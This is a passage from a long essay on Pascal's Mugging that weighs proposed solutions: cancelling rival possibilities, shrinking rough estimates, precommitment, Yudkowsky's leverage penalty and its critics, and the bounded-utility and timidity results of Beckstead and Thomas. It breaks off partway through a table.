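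Both sides have a point, because they are talking about promises of different sizes. People can keep modest promises by ordinary means, but they are less likely to have the means to keep larger ones, which is why Bostrom's Pascal doubted that the mugger had 20,000 livres. Beyond anything a human being could deliver, only magic could fulfil the promise, and the probability that the mugger will keep it may then level off as the promise grows. Under the universal prior, that probability falls very slowly. A clever mugger would therefore start with a promise far beyond human means.

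Another commenter would treat a prior and a utility function as incompatible if the probability times the utility can grow without limit when only the promised number changes. This requirement is clear, but it doesn't explain why a large promise should be so improbable. Someone else in the thread points out that if one limit applied to all possible evidence, there would be an amount of utility so great that the agent could never believe it was attainable, even if it was.

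*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that the probability that a mugger will keep his promise should fall exactly in proportion to the reward he promises, and no faster. If it falls faster, an agent who refuses to pay 20 dollars for one huge reward may still pay a penny 2,000 times for a 2,000th of that reward each time, even though the total payment and reward are the same. A proportional fall doesn't prevent this, although the essay claims it does. If any promise is worth 10 cents to the agent regardless of its size, she will refuse to pay 20 dollars for the large one but pay a penny for each of the small ones. In both cases, her mistake is to judge the mugger's honesty separately for each of the 2,000 small promises, when it is a single fact that applies to all of them.

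### Rewards for refusing

Hiller and Hasan's "many muggers" reply would protect Pascal even if larger promises were no less likely to be honest. In their dialogue, a stranger interrupts as Pascal is about to hand over his wallet. The stranger asks the mugger to imagine that someone else in the alley will give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing the mugger. The mugger calls this outlandish, but he has been arguing that Pascal can't assign outlandish possibilities zero probability. He then protests that he has given his word, while the other possibilities are idle speculation. Pascal answers that both stories overturn the laws of nature as he knows them, and that he finds them equally likely.

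The stranger argues that each remote outcome of paying has an equally likely and equally good counterpart among the remote outcomes of refusing. This does not require all remote outcomes to be equally likely. For example, if Pascal hands over his wallet, it might grow wings in the mugger's house and fly into the sink, and if he keeps it, it might do the same in his own house. On this view, the mugger's trick is to draw attention to only one set of outcomes. Once Pascal considers both sets, they cancel, and he can decide based on what the wallet is worth to him.

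This is persuasive when nobody has made an offer, as with the silent person in the stadium crowd. It is much less persuasive when someone has, because Yudkowsky objects that the two sides must balance exactly. Bostrom's mugger offered an expected 100 happy days for a wallet worth one, so Pascal should refuse only if the rival possibility is at least 99% as probable. If the mugger promises $10^{30}$ days at the same odds of 1 in $10^{16}$, the two probabilities must match to within one part in 100 trillion. An agent who calculates them with the universal prior has no reason to expect such a match. If a being who rewards payment takes one bit less to describe than one who rewards refusal, it gets twice the probability.

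Hiller and Hasan reply that some of these possibilities may be objectively more likely than others, but Pascal has no reason to give either side a greater total value. However, lacking a reason to favour either side doesn't give him a reason to think they are exactly equal. Even if they were equal at first, a little evidence would make them unequal. Suppose the mugger has approached Pascal several times before about small sums, and has always kept his promises. It would be strange to deny that this record connects payment with reward at least slightly, and even a very weak connection decides the matter if the promise is large enough. The stranger accepts that if the totals were not equal, then maybe Pascal should take the offer.

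### Planning for one's own mistakes

Pascal may also be bad at judging how honest a mugger is. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's story just after the mugging. Pascal is happy with his deal, but his friend Arnauld warns him that a gang is looking for people like him, and asks him to plan for the next mugger. Pascal expects to accept any offer whose probability times its reward exceeds the value of his wallet, which is 1, and this policy seems just as good when he plans ahead. But Arnauld points out that Pascal may get the probability wrong. If it is really $10^{-19}$ instead of $10^{-16}$, an offer of $10^{18}$ days is worth only a tenth of a day.

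In a simple starting model, half of the muggers have a probability of $10^{-16}$ of being honest, given how they look, and the other half have a probability of $10^{-20}$. Pascal can't tell the two groups apart, so his estimate is right only as often as a coin toss. He tells the mugger his estimate, $p$, and the mugger offers him $1.5/p$ happy days, which Pascal will see as an expected profit of 50%.

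Since the estimate contains no information, the average probability of honesty is the same whichever estimate he makes:

$$\frac{10^{-16} + 10^{-20}}{2} \approx 5 \times 10^{-17}$$

Multiplying this by the reward gives the value of accepting, as Pascal sees it when he makes his plan:

| Pascal's estimate | Happy days offered | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-16}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ | 0.75 |
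| $10^{-20}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ | about 7,500 |

Pascal should plan to refuse the mugger who looks more honest and pay the one who looks shady, because the shady one promises 10,000 times as much to make up for Pascal's low estimate of his honesty. Half the time, that estimate is far too low.

Pascal finds this bizarre. He objects that if he knew his estimates were worthless, he would ignore them and keep his average of $5 \times 10^{-17}$. But then he should plan to pay every mugger whose offer is profitable at those odds. Arnauld replies that the real Pascal is not completely hopeless at judging people, so he ought to adjust his estimate a little, and he can get the size of the adjustment wrong.

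The plan protects Pascal only from muggers who offer too little. A mugger who looked honest would get the wallet by offering slightly more than double its contents, rather than one and a half times, and the original hundredfold offer would still be worth 50 times the contents. The model also assumes that muggers do not respond to the plan. If they heard that Pascal pays people who look untrustworthy, they could easily make themselves look less trustworthy.

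Russell then considers errors in log odds, which for tiny probabilities are almost equal to the base-10 exponent, so a probability of $10^{-16}$ has log odds of about −16. If Pascal is as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low, his guesses are unbiased on this scale, but on average they overstate the probability. For example, if the true probability is $10^{-15}$ and he guesses $10^{-14}$, $10^{-15}$ and $10^{-16}$ equally often, his average guess is $3.7 \times 10^{-15}$. Russell sees this as a principled reason to expect people to overestimate very small probabilities, and therefore to scale down the value of long shots.

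His numerical example does not support this as well as it seems to. Before meeting a mugger, Pascal's uncertainty about the right probability follows a bell curve centred on −16, with a standard deviation of 2. His errors have a standard deviation of 3. Arnauld concludes that an estimate of $10^{-12}$ should be cut by a factor of 225. The usual way to combine two bell curves is to weight the centre of each by one divided by its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation:

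$$\frac{-16/4 \; - \; 12/9}{1/4 + 1/9} \approx -14.8$$

The median of Pascal's new distribution is therefore about $1.7 \times 10^{-15}$, almost 600 times lower than his estimate. But expected utility depends on the *average* probability, which a few high possibilities pull far above the median. Pascal is still uncertain by about 1.7 orders of magnitude in each direction, which makes the average about $2.6 \times 10^{-12}$, so he should raise his estimate by a factor of 2.6. Under these assumptions, the correction lowers only estimates above about $4 \times 10^{-12}$.

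This makes Pascal even easier to mug than the dialogue suggests, but Russell's more general conclusion still holds. Whether to scale an offer up or down depends on the kinds and sizes of one's mistakes. Any such correction is finite, so some offers will always be large enough to overcome it.

### Shrinking a rough estimate

*Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), by Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, offers a better-known correction. It compares a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. A beer-rating site adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each with the site's average score of 3.66. The same formula gives the new restaurant about 3.97 and the older one about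 4.70.

Karnofsky treats the value of an action in the same way. Experience gives the agent a prior for how much good her actions do, and someone's estimate of a particular action is a noisy measurement. Dario Amodei worked out the formula for the case where both the prior and the measurement error follow bell curves. It is the same weighting that gave −14.8 for Pascal. Set the average action at 0 and the standard deviation of the prior at 1. If an estimate of $X$ has an error with standard deviation $s$, the adjusted value is

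$$\frac{X}{1 + s^2}$$

An estimate of 10 with an error of only 0.1 becomes 9.9 after adjustment, so the agent can take a precise estimate almost literally. The mugger's claim is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or $2X$, so Karnofsky sets the error equal to $X$, which gives an adjusted value of $X/(X^2+1)$. A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01, so the offer loses value as the mugger promises more. Karnofsky says this matches his intuition that a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than a threat to harm 100.

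He contrasts this with a common attempt at caution that, in his model, discounts the estimate much too little when $X$ is huge. People say that even if an estimate is 99.99% likely to be completely wrong, the action is still worth $0.0001X$, which they regard as a large discount.

The formula protects against the mugger only because Karnofsky lets the error grow with the claim. If the error always had a standard deviation of 10, the adjusted value would be $X/101$, which grows without limit as $X$ increases. It is reasonable to think that wilder estimates are rougher, but the agent needs some way to judge how much rougher.

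Toby Ord raised another objection in the comments on the post. He agreed that one should adjust estimates in the light of a prior, but said that a bell curve is the wrong shape for Pascal's Mugging, even on a logarithmic scale. A bell curve falls so fast that its density 10 standard deviations from the centre is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ times its density at the centre, and at 100 standard deviations the ratio is below $10^{-2{,}000}$. An agent with this prior has practically ruled out the mugger's story before hearing it. If she instead gave the story a fixed probability, as Bostrom's Pascal does, its expected value would rise with the promised reward, as before.

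Karnofsky replied that bell curves, ordinary or logarithmic, are more reasonable here than Ord thinks, and that most of his argument does not depend on them. But extreme estimates overcome the logarithmic version more easily. Suppose a typical action is worth 1, with a spread of one order of magnitude, and an estimate is typically wrong by three orders of magnitude. An estimate of $10^{100}$ then shrinks to about $10^{10}$ at the middle of the new distribution, which is more than enough to make her pay. To get Karnofsky's result, she has to assume that the error, measured in orders of magnitude, grows with the claim.

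The model also doesn't account for motive. Its errors are unintentional and as likely to be too high as too low. A mugger's number isn't a measurement, so perhaps it should carry no weight. Karnofsky does discuss motives elsewhere in the post, where he argues that if donors simply gave to whichever charity had the highest estimate, charities would have a strong incentive to announce the most impressive programmes and hide details that might lower their estimates.

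He puts much more weight on a conclusion that several unrelated lines of argument support. In his model, one estimate of 10 with an error of 10 leads to a final estimate of about 0.1, but 100 such estimates, if independent, lead to a final estimate of 5. If a mugger brings 100 friends to vouch for him, their statements are not independent, so they should count for little more than his own.

### Refusing in advance

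If paying attracts muggers, the agent might do better to commit in advance never to pay. *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that such a commitment solves Yudkowsky's version, in which the mugger threatens to kill people. The agent commits to ignoring all blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides, so someone who knows about her commitment has nothing to gain by threatening her.

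This is good advice about ordinary blackmailers, but some people might not know about the commitment or might enjoy carrying out threats. Suppose that if she always refuses, there is a $10^{-20}$ chance that someone will threaten her and carry out the threat. If she always pays, she will get a hundred times as many such threats. If one in ten of the people making them does the harm anyway, the chance of harm is $10^{-19}$, so refusing is safer. But if only one in a thousand does, it is $10^{-21}$, and paying is safer. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, either difference outweighs everything else she cares about, and nobody can estimate these numbers well enough to know which policy is better. The commitment therefore removes the problem only if she has a reason besides expected utility to keep it.

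It does not cover Bostrom's version, in which the mugger makes Pascal an offer and tells him to think of it as foreign trade, since his currency is worth a lot in the Seventh Dimension. Someone who accepts mutually beneficial trades has no reason to refuse this one except doubt that the mugger is telling the truth.

An expected-utility maximiser could also commit herself to refusing offers. This would keep liars away, but she would also give up any honest offers. When she makes the commitment, she has to compare what she would save with what she would lose, and a large enough promise makes the loss look greater. Russell's Pascal binds himself to whatever plan he chooses, and he still plans to pay some of the muggers.

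A mugger can also turn a threat into an offer by saying that the 3^^^^3 people are already in danger and that he will rescue them for five dollars, instead of threatening to kill them. Kaczmarek's warlord, who will release medicine in exchange for pocket change, could describe his demand either way. To apply her commitment, the agent would have to know whether the mugger caused the danger, and she has only his word for that.

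## Should the prior penalise claims of vast influence?

A credence that falls as the promise grows would stop the mugger. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal uses a formula for such a credence, but his only reason for it is that he wants a finite sum. Robin Hanson found another reason by counting how many people could have the influence that the mugger offers. Yudkowsky calls the resulting cut in the prior a leverage penalty. In *Pascal's Muggle*, he works out what an agent who adopted the penalty would have to believe. He recommends it in the end, though he calls the proposal weak even by his own standards.

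### Few people can decide the fate of many

Suppose a world has a million people, and each person's fate is decided by exactly one person. At most 1,000 people can each decide the fate of 1,000 people, because no two people can decide the same person's fate. Someone picked at random therefore has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of having that much influence. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the world, because among $N$ people, at most $N/X$ can each decide the fate of $X$ people, which is a share of $1/X$.

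Several people usually share responsibility for an outcome, so Yudkowsky defines sole responsibility loosely. He counts someone as solely responsible if the chain of causes includes no more than 10 people's decisions, and he allows each person's fate to be decided on up to 10 such occasions. At most 10 × 10 = 100 people are then responsible for any one person's fate, so the chance of being responsible for $X$ people is at most $100/X$. When $X$ is 3↑↑↑3, the factor of 100 hardly matters.

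The penalty applies to the claim that one person can affect many others, not to the claim that many people are in danger. The prior for an asteroid that would kill 8 billion people still comes from astronomy. The penalty lowers the prior that you, out of those 8 billion, are the one who can stop it. Overcoming the penalty takes about 33 bits of evidence, or a likelihood ratio of $2^{33}$, and someone sitting at the controls of the only suitable rocket has that much.

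The penalty should also apply to a bystander who overhears the mugger. Only a few people can ever stand next to someone who is about to decide the fate of $X$ others, so the bystander's position is about as improbable as the victim's. Without the penalty, the bystander could be nearly sure that the mugger was honest while the victim, looking at the same man, was sure that he was lying.

A mugger can avoid a penalty that counts only people by promising the victim herself 3↑↑↑3 years of happiness. Yudkowsky notes that the argument also works if it counts points in a network of causes and effects instead of people. A life of $X$ years has only one year that contains this decision, so finding yourself in that year is as improbable as being one particular person among $X$. This version also covers an agent that wants paperclips rather than happy people. It is less clear whether it covers a mugger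 who offers a single moment of pleasure 3↑↑↑3 times as intense as any other.

### Why a penalty on influence is not enough

The EA Forum's topic page *Pascal’s Mugging* describes a prior that gives someone roughly a 1-in-$10^n$ chance of being able to affect $10^n$ people. Like the rule that gave a promise of $x$ units a probability of $0.1/x$, this prior makes every offer worth the same. That value may still be too high, because if the probability is exactly $1/X$, every offer to save $X$ people has an expected value of one life saved.

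Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who offers to save 3↑↑↑3 people for 5 dollars. The victim calculates that this amounts to one expected life for 5 dollars, so she asks whether he would save a 500th as many people for a penny. He agrees and she gladly pays, because she considers the smaller promise 500 times as probable and so also worth one expected life. The mugger has earned a penny just by naming a number, and he could have asked for anything she values less than a life.

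The offers also add up without limit, as in the St Petersburg game. A $1/X$ chance of saving $X$ people is worth one life in expectation, a $1/(X+1)$ chance of saving $X+1$ people is worth another, and so on.

Yudkowsky therefore keeps the universal prior's penalty for complexity and multiplies it by the leverage penalty. If a hypothesis takes $K$ bits to describe and says that you can save $X$ people, it contributes at most

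$$2^{-K} \times \frac{100}{X} \times X = 100 \times 2^{-K}$$

lives to the expected value of an action. The weights $2^{-K}$ add up to no more than 1, so the whole sum comes to no more than 100 lives. A mugger whose story takes 100 bits to describe is offering less than $10^{-28}$ of a life, which isn't worth a penny.

De Blanc's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the combined prior has no computable floor.

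The leverage penalty does not follow from the requirement that the probabilities of all possible population sizes add up to 1. That requirement makes most large numbers very improbable, but the mugger needs only a few exceptions. For example, a prior could give a probability of a half to ten people, a quarter to a googol and a quarter to a googolplex, and these add up to 1. The universal prior similarly favours the few enormous numbers that have short descriptions, which are the ones a mugger can name.

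### The victim who cannot believe her eyes

Pascal's Muggle is a victim who assigns a probability of about one in a googolplex to a mugger's promise to save a googolplex lives, and so keeps her 5 dollars. The mugger's clothes then turn into black robes containing tiny galaxies. A gap opens in the sky and shows him sitting at a console with a green button, while people in the next street scream. She still refuses, because she is willing to believe that he is a Matrix Lord but not that he will save a googolplex people.

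Given her prior, she is right. She would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a googolplex, and no experience can supply it, because her neurons could have rearranged themselves by accident to produce the same experience, and the chance of that, though tiny, is far higher than one in a googolplex. Yudkowsky estimates that the strongest evidence anyone could take in over a century has a likelihood ratio of $10^{10^{26}}$, and thinks even this is absurdly generous. A googolplex is $10^{10^{100}}$, so that evidence would cancel only $10^{26}$ of the $10^{100}$ zeros in her odds, and in practice her prior works like a prior of zero.

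A few days later, she is at work in a physics institute when a colleague shows her simple equations that exactly fit everything telescopes have recorded about dark energy. The victim works out that if the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to run computations that support about a googolplex people. Since a war today could prevent those people from existing, we could now affect a googolplex lives. She concludes that the equations must be false.

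Her colleague wonders whether the equations could be true if our actions made no difference to that future. The victim replies that only about 100 billion people have ever lived, so one person's share of the influence can hardly be less than one part in ten trillion. Dividing a googolplex by ten trillion still leaves a number far too large for her to believe in.

Someone whose prior penalises claims of vast influence would reject some physical theories only because of what people might one day do with them, and no experiment could change her mind. This is a much worse mistake than losing 5 dollars to the mugger's silly offer.

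### Which improbable positions can evidence establish?

The penalty does far less damage to ordinary beliefs than the story suggests, because most large numbers that come up in practice are far smaller than a googolplex. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that under a $1/X$ prior, the chance that humanity can do anything about global warming would start at one in hundreds of billions or trillions, since so many future people are at stake. But overcoming odds of a trillion to one takes only about 40 bits of evidence, which is easy to get.

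Yudkowsky tries a much larger case. Suppose that the galaxies within our reach could one day support $10^{80}$ centuries of life, and that this depends on the 100 billion people who have lived on Earth so far. With $10^{11}$ deciders and 10 occasions each, the prior probability of being in such a position is

$$\frac{10^{11} \times 10}{10^{80}} = 10^{-68}$$

Overcoming the prior penalty takes about 226 bits of evidence. If this picture of the future is right, only about $10^{11}$ of the $10^{80}$ centuries belong to people living on Earth this early. An experience that only such people have, such as looking around the room, therefore favours being one of them by about $10^{69}$ to 1, which is enough evidence. Someone who thinks she is also among the 10,000 people who do most to protect that future needs only about 23 more bits, because most of the improbability lies in being on Earth this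 early.

The agent might instead suspect that she is living in a simulation of the past. If there are $10^{20}$ such simulations for every real past, her expected influence shrinks accordingly, though it may still be large. The leverage penalty requires only that her experiences be at least as rare as the influence she thinks she has, so it doesn't force her to believe she is in a simulation.

The mugger's offer fails this requirement. Suppose one person in $10^{30}$ hallucinates a torn sky and a man with a button. In a world of a googolplex people, the number of hallucinators is a googolplex divided by $10^{30}$. That is vastly more than the hundred people, at most, who are really in that position, so almost everyone who has the experience is wrong about what it means.

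An agent can also become a muggle without extreme numbers. Yudkowsky describes someone who accepts at face value that she has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something important, and then dismisses all evidence that she is that one in a million, because deluded people also think they have such evidence. She is treating a prior of $10^{-6}$ as if it were as hard to overcome as a prior of one in a googolplex.

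### What an adversary can still gain

Yudkowsky noticed only later that the victim might have to pay after all. When she woke up that morning, she would have given the torn sky a probability of less than one in a billion. If the mugger's story makes the sight likely, it is evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least a billion, so she should raise the probability of his claim from $1/X$ to $10^9/X$. Saving $X$ lives at that probability is worth

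$$\frac{10^9}{X} \times X = 10^9$$

lives. She hands over the 5 dollars while telling him that he is almost certainly lying. She would do exactly the same if he had offered to save 3↑↑↑4 people instead of 3↑↑↑3, because $X$ cancels.

The figure of a billion lives is based on the leverage penalty alone. Adding the complexity penalty makes the prior for a story that takes 40 bits to describe about a trillion times lower. Billion-to-one evidence then makes the offer worth about a thousandth of a life, and she needs trillion-to-one evidence before it is worth about one.

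An adversary therefore gains nothing just by naming a larger number, which was his easiest trick, but he can still profit by staging evidence. Suppose he uses a projector that nobody has heard of to put on a show that the agent thinks only one impostor in $10^{15}$ could produce. With the 40-bit story, his offer is now worth about 900 lives to her, and he can demand anything she values less than that. If he had claimed to be able to save only one person, no show could have made the offer worth more than one life. A vast number therefore still helps him when he has evidence, because it lets him demand more as the evidence improves.

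Zvi Mowshowitz, who replied to Yudkowsky in 2017, would also refuse at first and pay once the sky opens, but for a different reason. Someone who can tear open the sky has easier ways to get 5 dollars, so they have little to gain by lying, and paying them doesn't encourage ordinary liars. Mowshowitz calls the leverage penalty "a crude hack". In his view, people who use it change their probabilities to make up for a fault in how they decide. He thinks they should instead ask what happens if they are the kind of agent that pays, because that affects which threats people make. Muggers carry guns, for example, because people don't hand over money to someone holding a banana.

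Yudkowsky answered that without a leverage penalty, even a tiny chance that the mugger is honest outweighs every such harm, because attracting more muggers is a problem in this world, while the promise concerns a googolplex of lives outside it. Mowshowitz replied that his choice also reflects what similar agents in all those other worlds would do, and that they cannot all get the chance to save so many people. He suggested that they can hope to save at most about one life each on average. This reply is reasonable, but it is also Hanson's counting argument. Mowshowitz has moved the leverage penalty from the agent's beliefs to her choice of policy, and has not shown that she can do without it.

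### Revising the prior after the fact

Yudkowsky is uneasy about a victim who pays while claiming that the chance of doing any good is $10^9$ in 3↑↑↑3. If the sky opened above him, he says, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong, hand over the money, and listen carefully to what the mugger said about probability.

An ordinary Bayesian who gives a claim a prior of $10^{-100}$ and then sees evidence of $10^{10}$ to 1 in its favour updates to $10^{-90}$ without questioning the prior or the evidence. Yudkowsky thinks this is the wrong response. An agent with well-calibrated priors should see such strong evidence for something so improbable only about once in ten billion days. If she sees it sooner, she should suspect that the evidence is weaker than it looks or that she chose the prior badly.

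The mugger in his dialogue argues that if a torn sky *would* make you take the claim seriously, your present probability can't be lower than about 1 in $10^{10^{26}}$, since no evidence could have raised it by a larger factor. Even that probability, multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 lives, is enough for the mugger to conclude that you should pay now, without waiting for the sky to tear.

Yudkowsky admits that refusing is logically incoherent, and attributes this to limited computing power. He compares it to a case in mathematics where you might give a theorem a probability of 50%, then see a lemma that obviously implies it, and give the theorem and the lemma together 90%. A conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts, but you hadn't thought of the lemma when you gave the first answer. In the same way, he says, seeing the sky open would teach him something about his prior that imagining it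 does not.

He calls this part of the proposal "formally a tad underspecified", which understates the problem. It doesn't settle how surprising the evidence must be or what the new prior should look like. The second gap matters a lot when the agent faces an adversary. Suppose the torn sky makes the agent drop the leverage penalty and give the mugger's claim a probability of 1 in 1,000. An offer to save a googolplex people then has an expected value of a thousandth of a googolplex lives, and the mugger can again raise the expected value by naming a larger number. An adversary would gain far more from evidence that makes the agent abandon her prior than from evidence that she only updates on.

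### Does anyone really have this prior?

Alex Mennen, another critic of the penalty, doubts that people refuse the mugger because they consider his claim as improbable as the penalty implies. Suppose that after the sky opens, the mugger adds that if he is telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 lives, a certain horse will win tomorrow. Most people would consider a small bet if the odds were good. A believer in the leverage penalty would see no reason to bet, because the tip depends on a claim she still considers practically impossible, and a horse race doesn't have vast stakes to make up for the low probability.

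Mennen also rejects the appeal to limited computing power. Someone with limited computing power may not have thought of a lemma, but you have just thought about the torn sky. If seeing it would raise your probability for the mugger's claim to 1 in 1,000, and you give such a sight a probability of $10^{-12}$, then you already give his claim a probability of at least $10^{-15}$. Someone whose probability is 1 in 3↑↑↑3 must be practically certain that she will never see evidence that justifies a 1-in-1,000 belief. This seems right, because a person who has worked through the example can't ignore the result just because the sky hasn't torn yet.

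A further objection concerns agents who choose one policy for all their exact copies. Suppose there are 3↑↑↑3 copies of you, and a genuine Matrix Lord visits one of them and kills the rest if that copy doesn't pay. If you are deciding what every copy will do, it doesn't matter which copy you are, so you don't have to assume you are in an unlikely position. The hypothesis is absurd, but it is short enough that its prior is far higher than 1 in 3↑↑↑3. It therefore seems to favour a policy of paying.

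Other people pointed out that a world with just as many copies and no Matrix Lord is far more probable. If one copy in ten billion meets an ordinary liar there, a policy of paying costs an enormous number of copies 5 dollars each, which outweighs the remote chance of saving the rest. In *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, Mennen accepts this but adds a larger world with (3↑↑↑3)² copies, where 3↑↑↑3 of them meet genuine Matrix Lords who each control the fate of 3↑↑↑3 others. That world favours paying, but an equally large world full of liars favours refusing, and so on. Mennen compares asking whether to pay with asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … equals 0 or 1.

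The dispute is about whether a world counts for more because it has more people. Suppose a coin toss determines whether one person exists or two, and everyone who exists can bet on how many there are. If you care about total winnings, you should bet on two people at odds of up to 2 to 1, because that bet pays out twice when it wins. By the same reasoning, a world with $X$ times as many people gets $X$ times the weight, which cancels the $1/X$ penalty from Hanson's argument. The penalty remains only if the agent first weighs the worlds without regard to population and then asks which of their inhabitants she might be. Mennen thinks an agent who values every life equally is not justified in doing that.

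### A penalty that learns

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, derives the same $1/X$ penalty without counting people. Gwern wants the agent to treat one large offer and many small ones alike, and says she can correct the scale of the penalty by experience. If she gives a promise of $x$ units a probability of $c/x$, every promise has an expected value of $c$ units, and she will pay 1 unit for it when $c$ is above 1. She lowers $c$ each time a mugger fails to deliver.

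Suppose $c$ starts at 1,000, which is far too trusting, and each broken promise halves it. After she has paid ten times, $c$ is about 0.98 and she refuses to pay again. Her losses are finite wherever $c$ starts, and if a mugger ever keeps a promise, she can raise $c$ again.

This works well against muggers who promise something by tomorrow, but badly against those who promise to save people in another dimension, because she never sees those promises fail. An adversary could also keep a few small promises to push $c$ back up to 1,000, then ask for 999 units and disappear.

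### A description of the world or a repair to the decision?

Yudkowsky accepts that a prior is meant to describe how the world might be, and asks what kind of world would make the combined penalty correct. His best answer is a multiverse that contains every universe a program can generate. Each universe has an amount of reality that halves with every extra bit of its program and is shared among everything inside the universe. A person who shares a universe with 3↑↑↑3 others would then be about 1/3↑↑↑3 as real as the whole universe. He calls this quantity "magical reality fluid" so that nobody, including himself, will mistake the phrase for an explanation.

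Mennen agrees that something like this would rescue the penalty. Suppose an agent believes that her share of reality is $10^{-100}$. On her view, nobody can control more than $10^{100}$ times what she has. A mugger who claims power over people with 3↑↑↑3 times her share is implying that her share is at most 1/3↑↑↑3, which she can reject as too improbable. But Mennen sees no strong reason to think that reality comes in a fixed amount. If it doesn't, an agent could still choose to care about experiences as though it did, but then it is hard to say why an experience in one place should matter more than the same experience somewhere else. This approach also limits how much value there can be, so the agent no longer has unbounded utility.

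*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* points out that Hanson's count fails outright if there are infinitely many people. If they are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, person 1 can decide the fate of people 1 to 1,000, person 2 the fate of people 1,001 to 2,000, and so on. Everyone then has power over 1,000 people, even though only one person decides each person's fate. Yudkowsky suggests that the problem may lie with infinity rather than the penalty. But some cosmologists take an infinite universe seriously, and it would be odd if their findings determined whether to pay the mugger.

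In a more recent defence of the penalty, which needs no such picture, the agent simply starts out extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. She gives infinite stakes a probability of zero, and her credence in finite stakes falls in proportion to their size. She can still vote in a close election among $N$ people, where she has about a $1/N$ chance of deciding a result that affects all $N$, because she has ordinary evidence for that chance. But she rejects the argument that she must act on a possibility because she can't rule it out.

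An obvious objection to penalising claims of vast influence is that it means choosing your beliefs because you dislike what follows from the alternatives. Defenders reply that everybody does this with Ockham's razor. If you start by giving every sequence of 100 coin tosses the same probability, then even after 99 heads the chance of heads on the next toss is still one half. To learn anything about the last toss from the first 99, you must already have favoured simple patterns, and justifying that preference by experience would be circular.

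The comparison shows that an unproved starting assumption isn't automatically irrational, but it gives the leverage penalty less support than its defenders need. An agent can't learn anything without some preference among patterns, but she can learn from coins and telescopes without the penalty, and can even believe the equations for dark energy. She would still lack a way to act on those beliefs without pursuing remote possibilities, though she might get one by changing her values or her decision rule instead.

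## What do bounded utility and other ways out cost?

To accept the equations for dark energy and still refuse the mugger, an agent can change what she values or how she chooses. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every such change commits her to some choices that look wrong.

In their example you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives you 10 years but works with probability 0.999. You accept, and he keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Your ticket has a 37% chance of working after 1,000 trades and a 1 in 22,000 chance after 10,000. After 50,000 trades you hold a ticket for $10^{50{,}000}$ years that has less than 1 chance in $10^{21}$ of working, and you die that night.

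It would be strange to refuse any one of these trades, since each offers ten times as much for a tiny loss of probability. But together they exchange a certain year of life for almost certain death. There are three ways to respond:

- A reckless agent takes all the trades. She will give up any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain.
- A timid agent stops somewhere. At that point she refuses to give up a sliver of probability, however much the devil adds to the payoff.
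- An agent with non-transitive preferences likes each ticket better than the one before, but doesn't like the last better than the first.

Nobody can avoid timidity, recklessness and intransitive preferences all at once. If you are never timid, then whatever ticket you hold, some larger payoff makes up for a slightly lower probability of winning. Repeating this trade enough times makes the probability as small as you like. If your preferences are also transitive, you prefer the last ticket to the first, which makes you reckless.

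Slight falls can take the probability below 1%, say, and can't be forced to shrink so quickly that it approaches 1% without ever reaching it. By definition, every probability has some range of neighbours on both sides that count as close to it. Once the probability is near enough to 1%, one slight fall therefore takes it to 1% and another takes it below. The argument does not assume expected utility.

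Beckstead and Thomas think their results give some reason to take non-transitivity more seriously, but they leave it to other writers and concentrate on the drawbacks of being timid or reckless.

### Putting a limit on utility

The most natural way to refuse the devil is to hold that extra years eventually add almost nothing. Suppose that $x$ happy years have a utility of

$$u(x) = \frac{x}{x + 10^6}$$

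which rises with every year but never reaches 1. An agent with these values accepts nine trades, which gives her a 99.1% chance of a billion years, and then stops. A billion years have a utility of about 0.999001. No number of years is worth more than 1, and 0.999 times 1 is slightly less than 0.999001, so nothing the devil could add would persuade her to make the tenth trade. For someone who maximises expected utility, bounded utility always implies timidity in this way, and unbounded utility always implies recklessness.

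De Blanc's theorem also doesn't apply to her if her utility is bounded. If every outcome has a utility between $-M$ and $M$, then any probability-weighted average of those utilities is also between $-M$ and $M$, so her expected utilities always converge.

Kosonen points out that bounded utility is the orthodox view in decision theory, because the usual axioms imply it once gambles can have infinitely many outcomes. Without a bound, a St Petersburg game can have infinite expected utility, which violates Continuity just as the infinite reward in Pascal's Wager does.

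A bound, however, only caps what the mugger's promise can be worth. Suppose Pascal's utility can't exceed $10^{20}$ happy days, and his wallet is worth one. He can safely ignore any story with a probability below $10^{-20}$, however much the mugger promises. But Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger a 1 in $10^{16}$ chance of delivering, so a big enough promise is worth almost 10,000 days and he hands over the wallet. He would keep it if the probability were $10^{-22}$, but evidence for the story with a likelihood ratio of a little over 100 would be enough to change his decision.

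Pascal could choose a bound below $10^{16}$ days. This may be reasonable if he cares only about his own life, since $10^{16}$ days is about 27 trillion years. It is much less reasonable if he cares about everyone. The lives of the 8 billion people now on Earth will together last about $2 \times 10^{14}$ days, so he would have to hold that no future, however long and happy, could be worth fifty times as much as those lives. That is a large concession to make just to refuse one mugger, and it wouldn't protect him from another whose story was slightly more believable.

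### What a timid agent overlooks

An agent whose utility is near its upper bound can do little more good, and how near it is may depend on things she can't affect. If enough people in remote galaxies lived well long ago, greatly improving the lives of everyone now in extreme poverty would have only trivial value.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory has a version of this problem, with or without a bound on utility. The table gives the number of happy lives under each of three options, where $q$ is a tiny fraction of $p$ and $N$ is vastly larger than $n$.

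| Probability | $p$ | $q$ | the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
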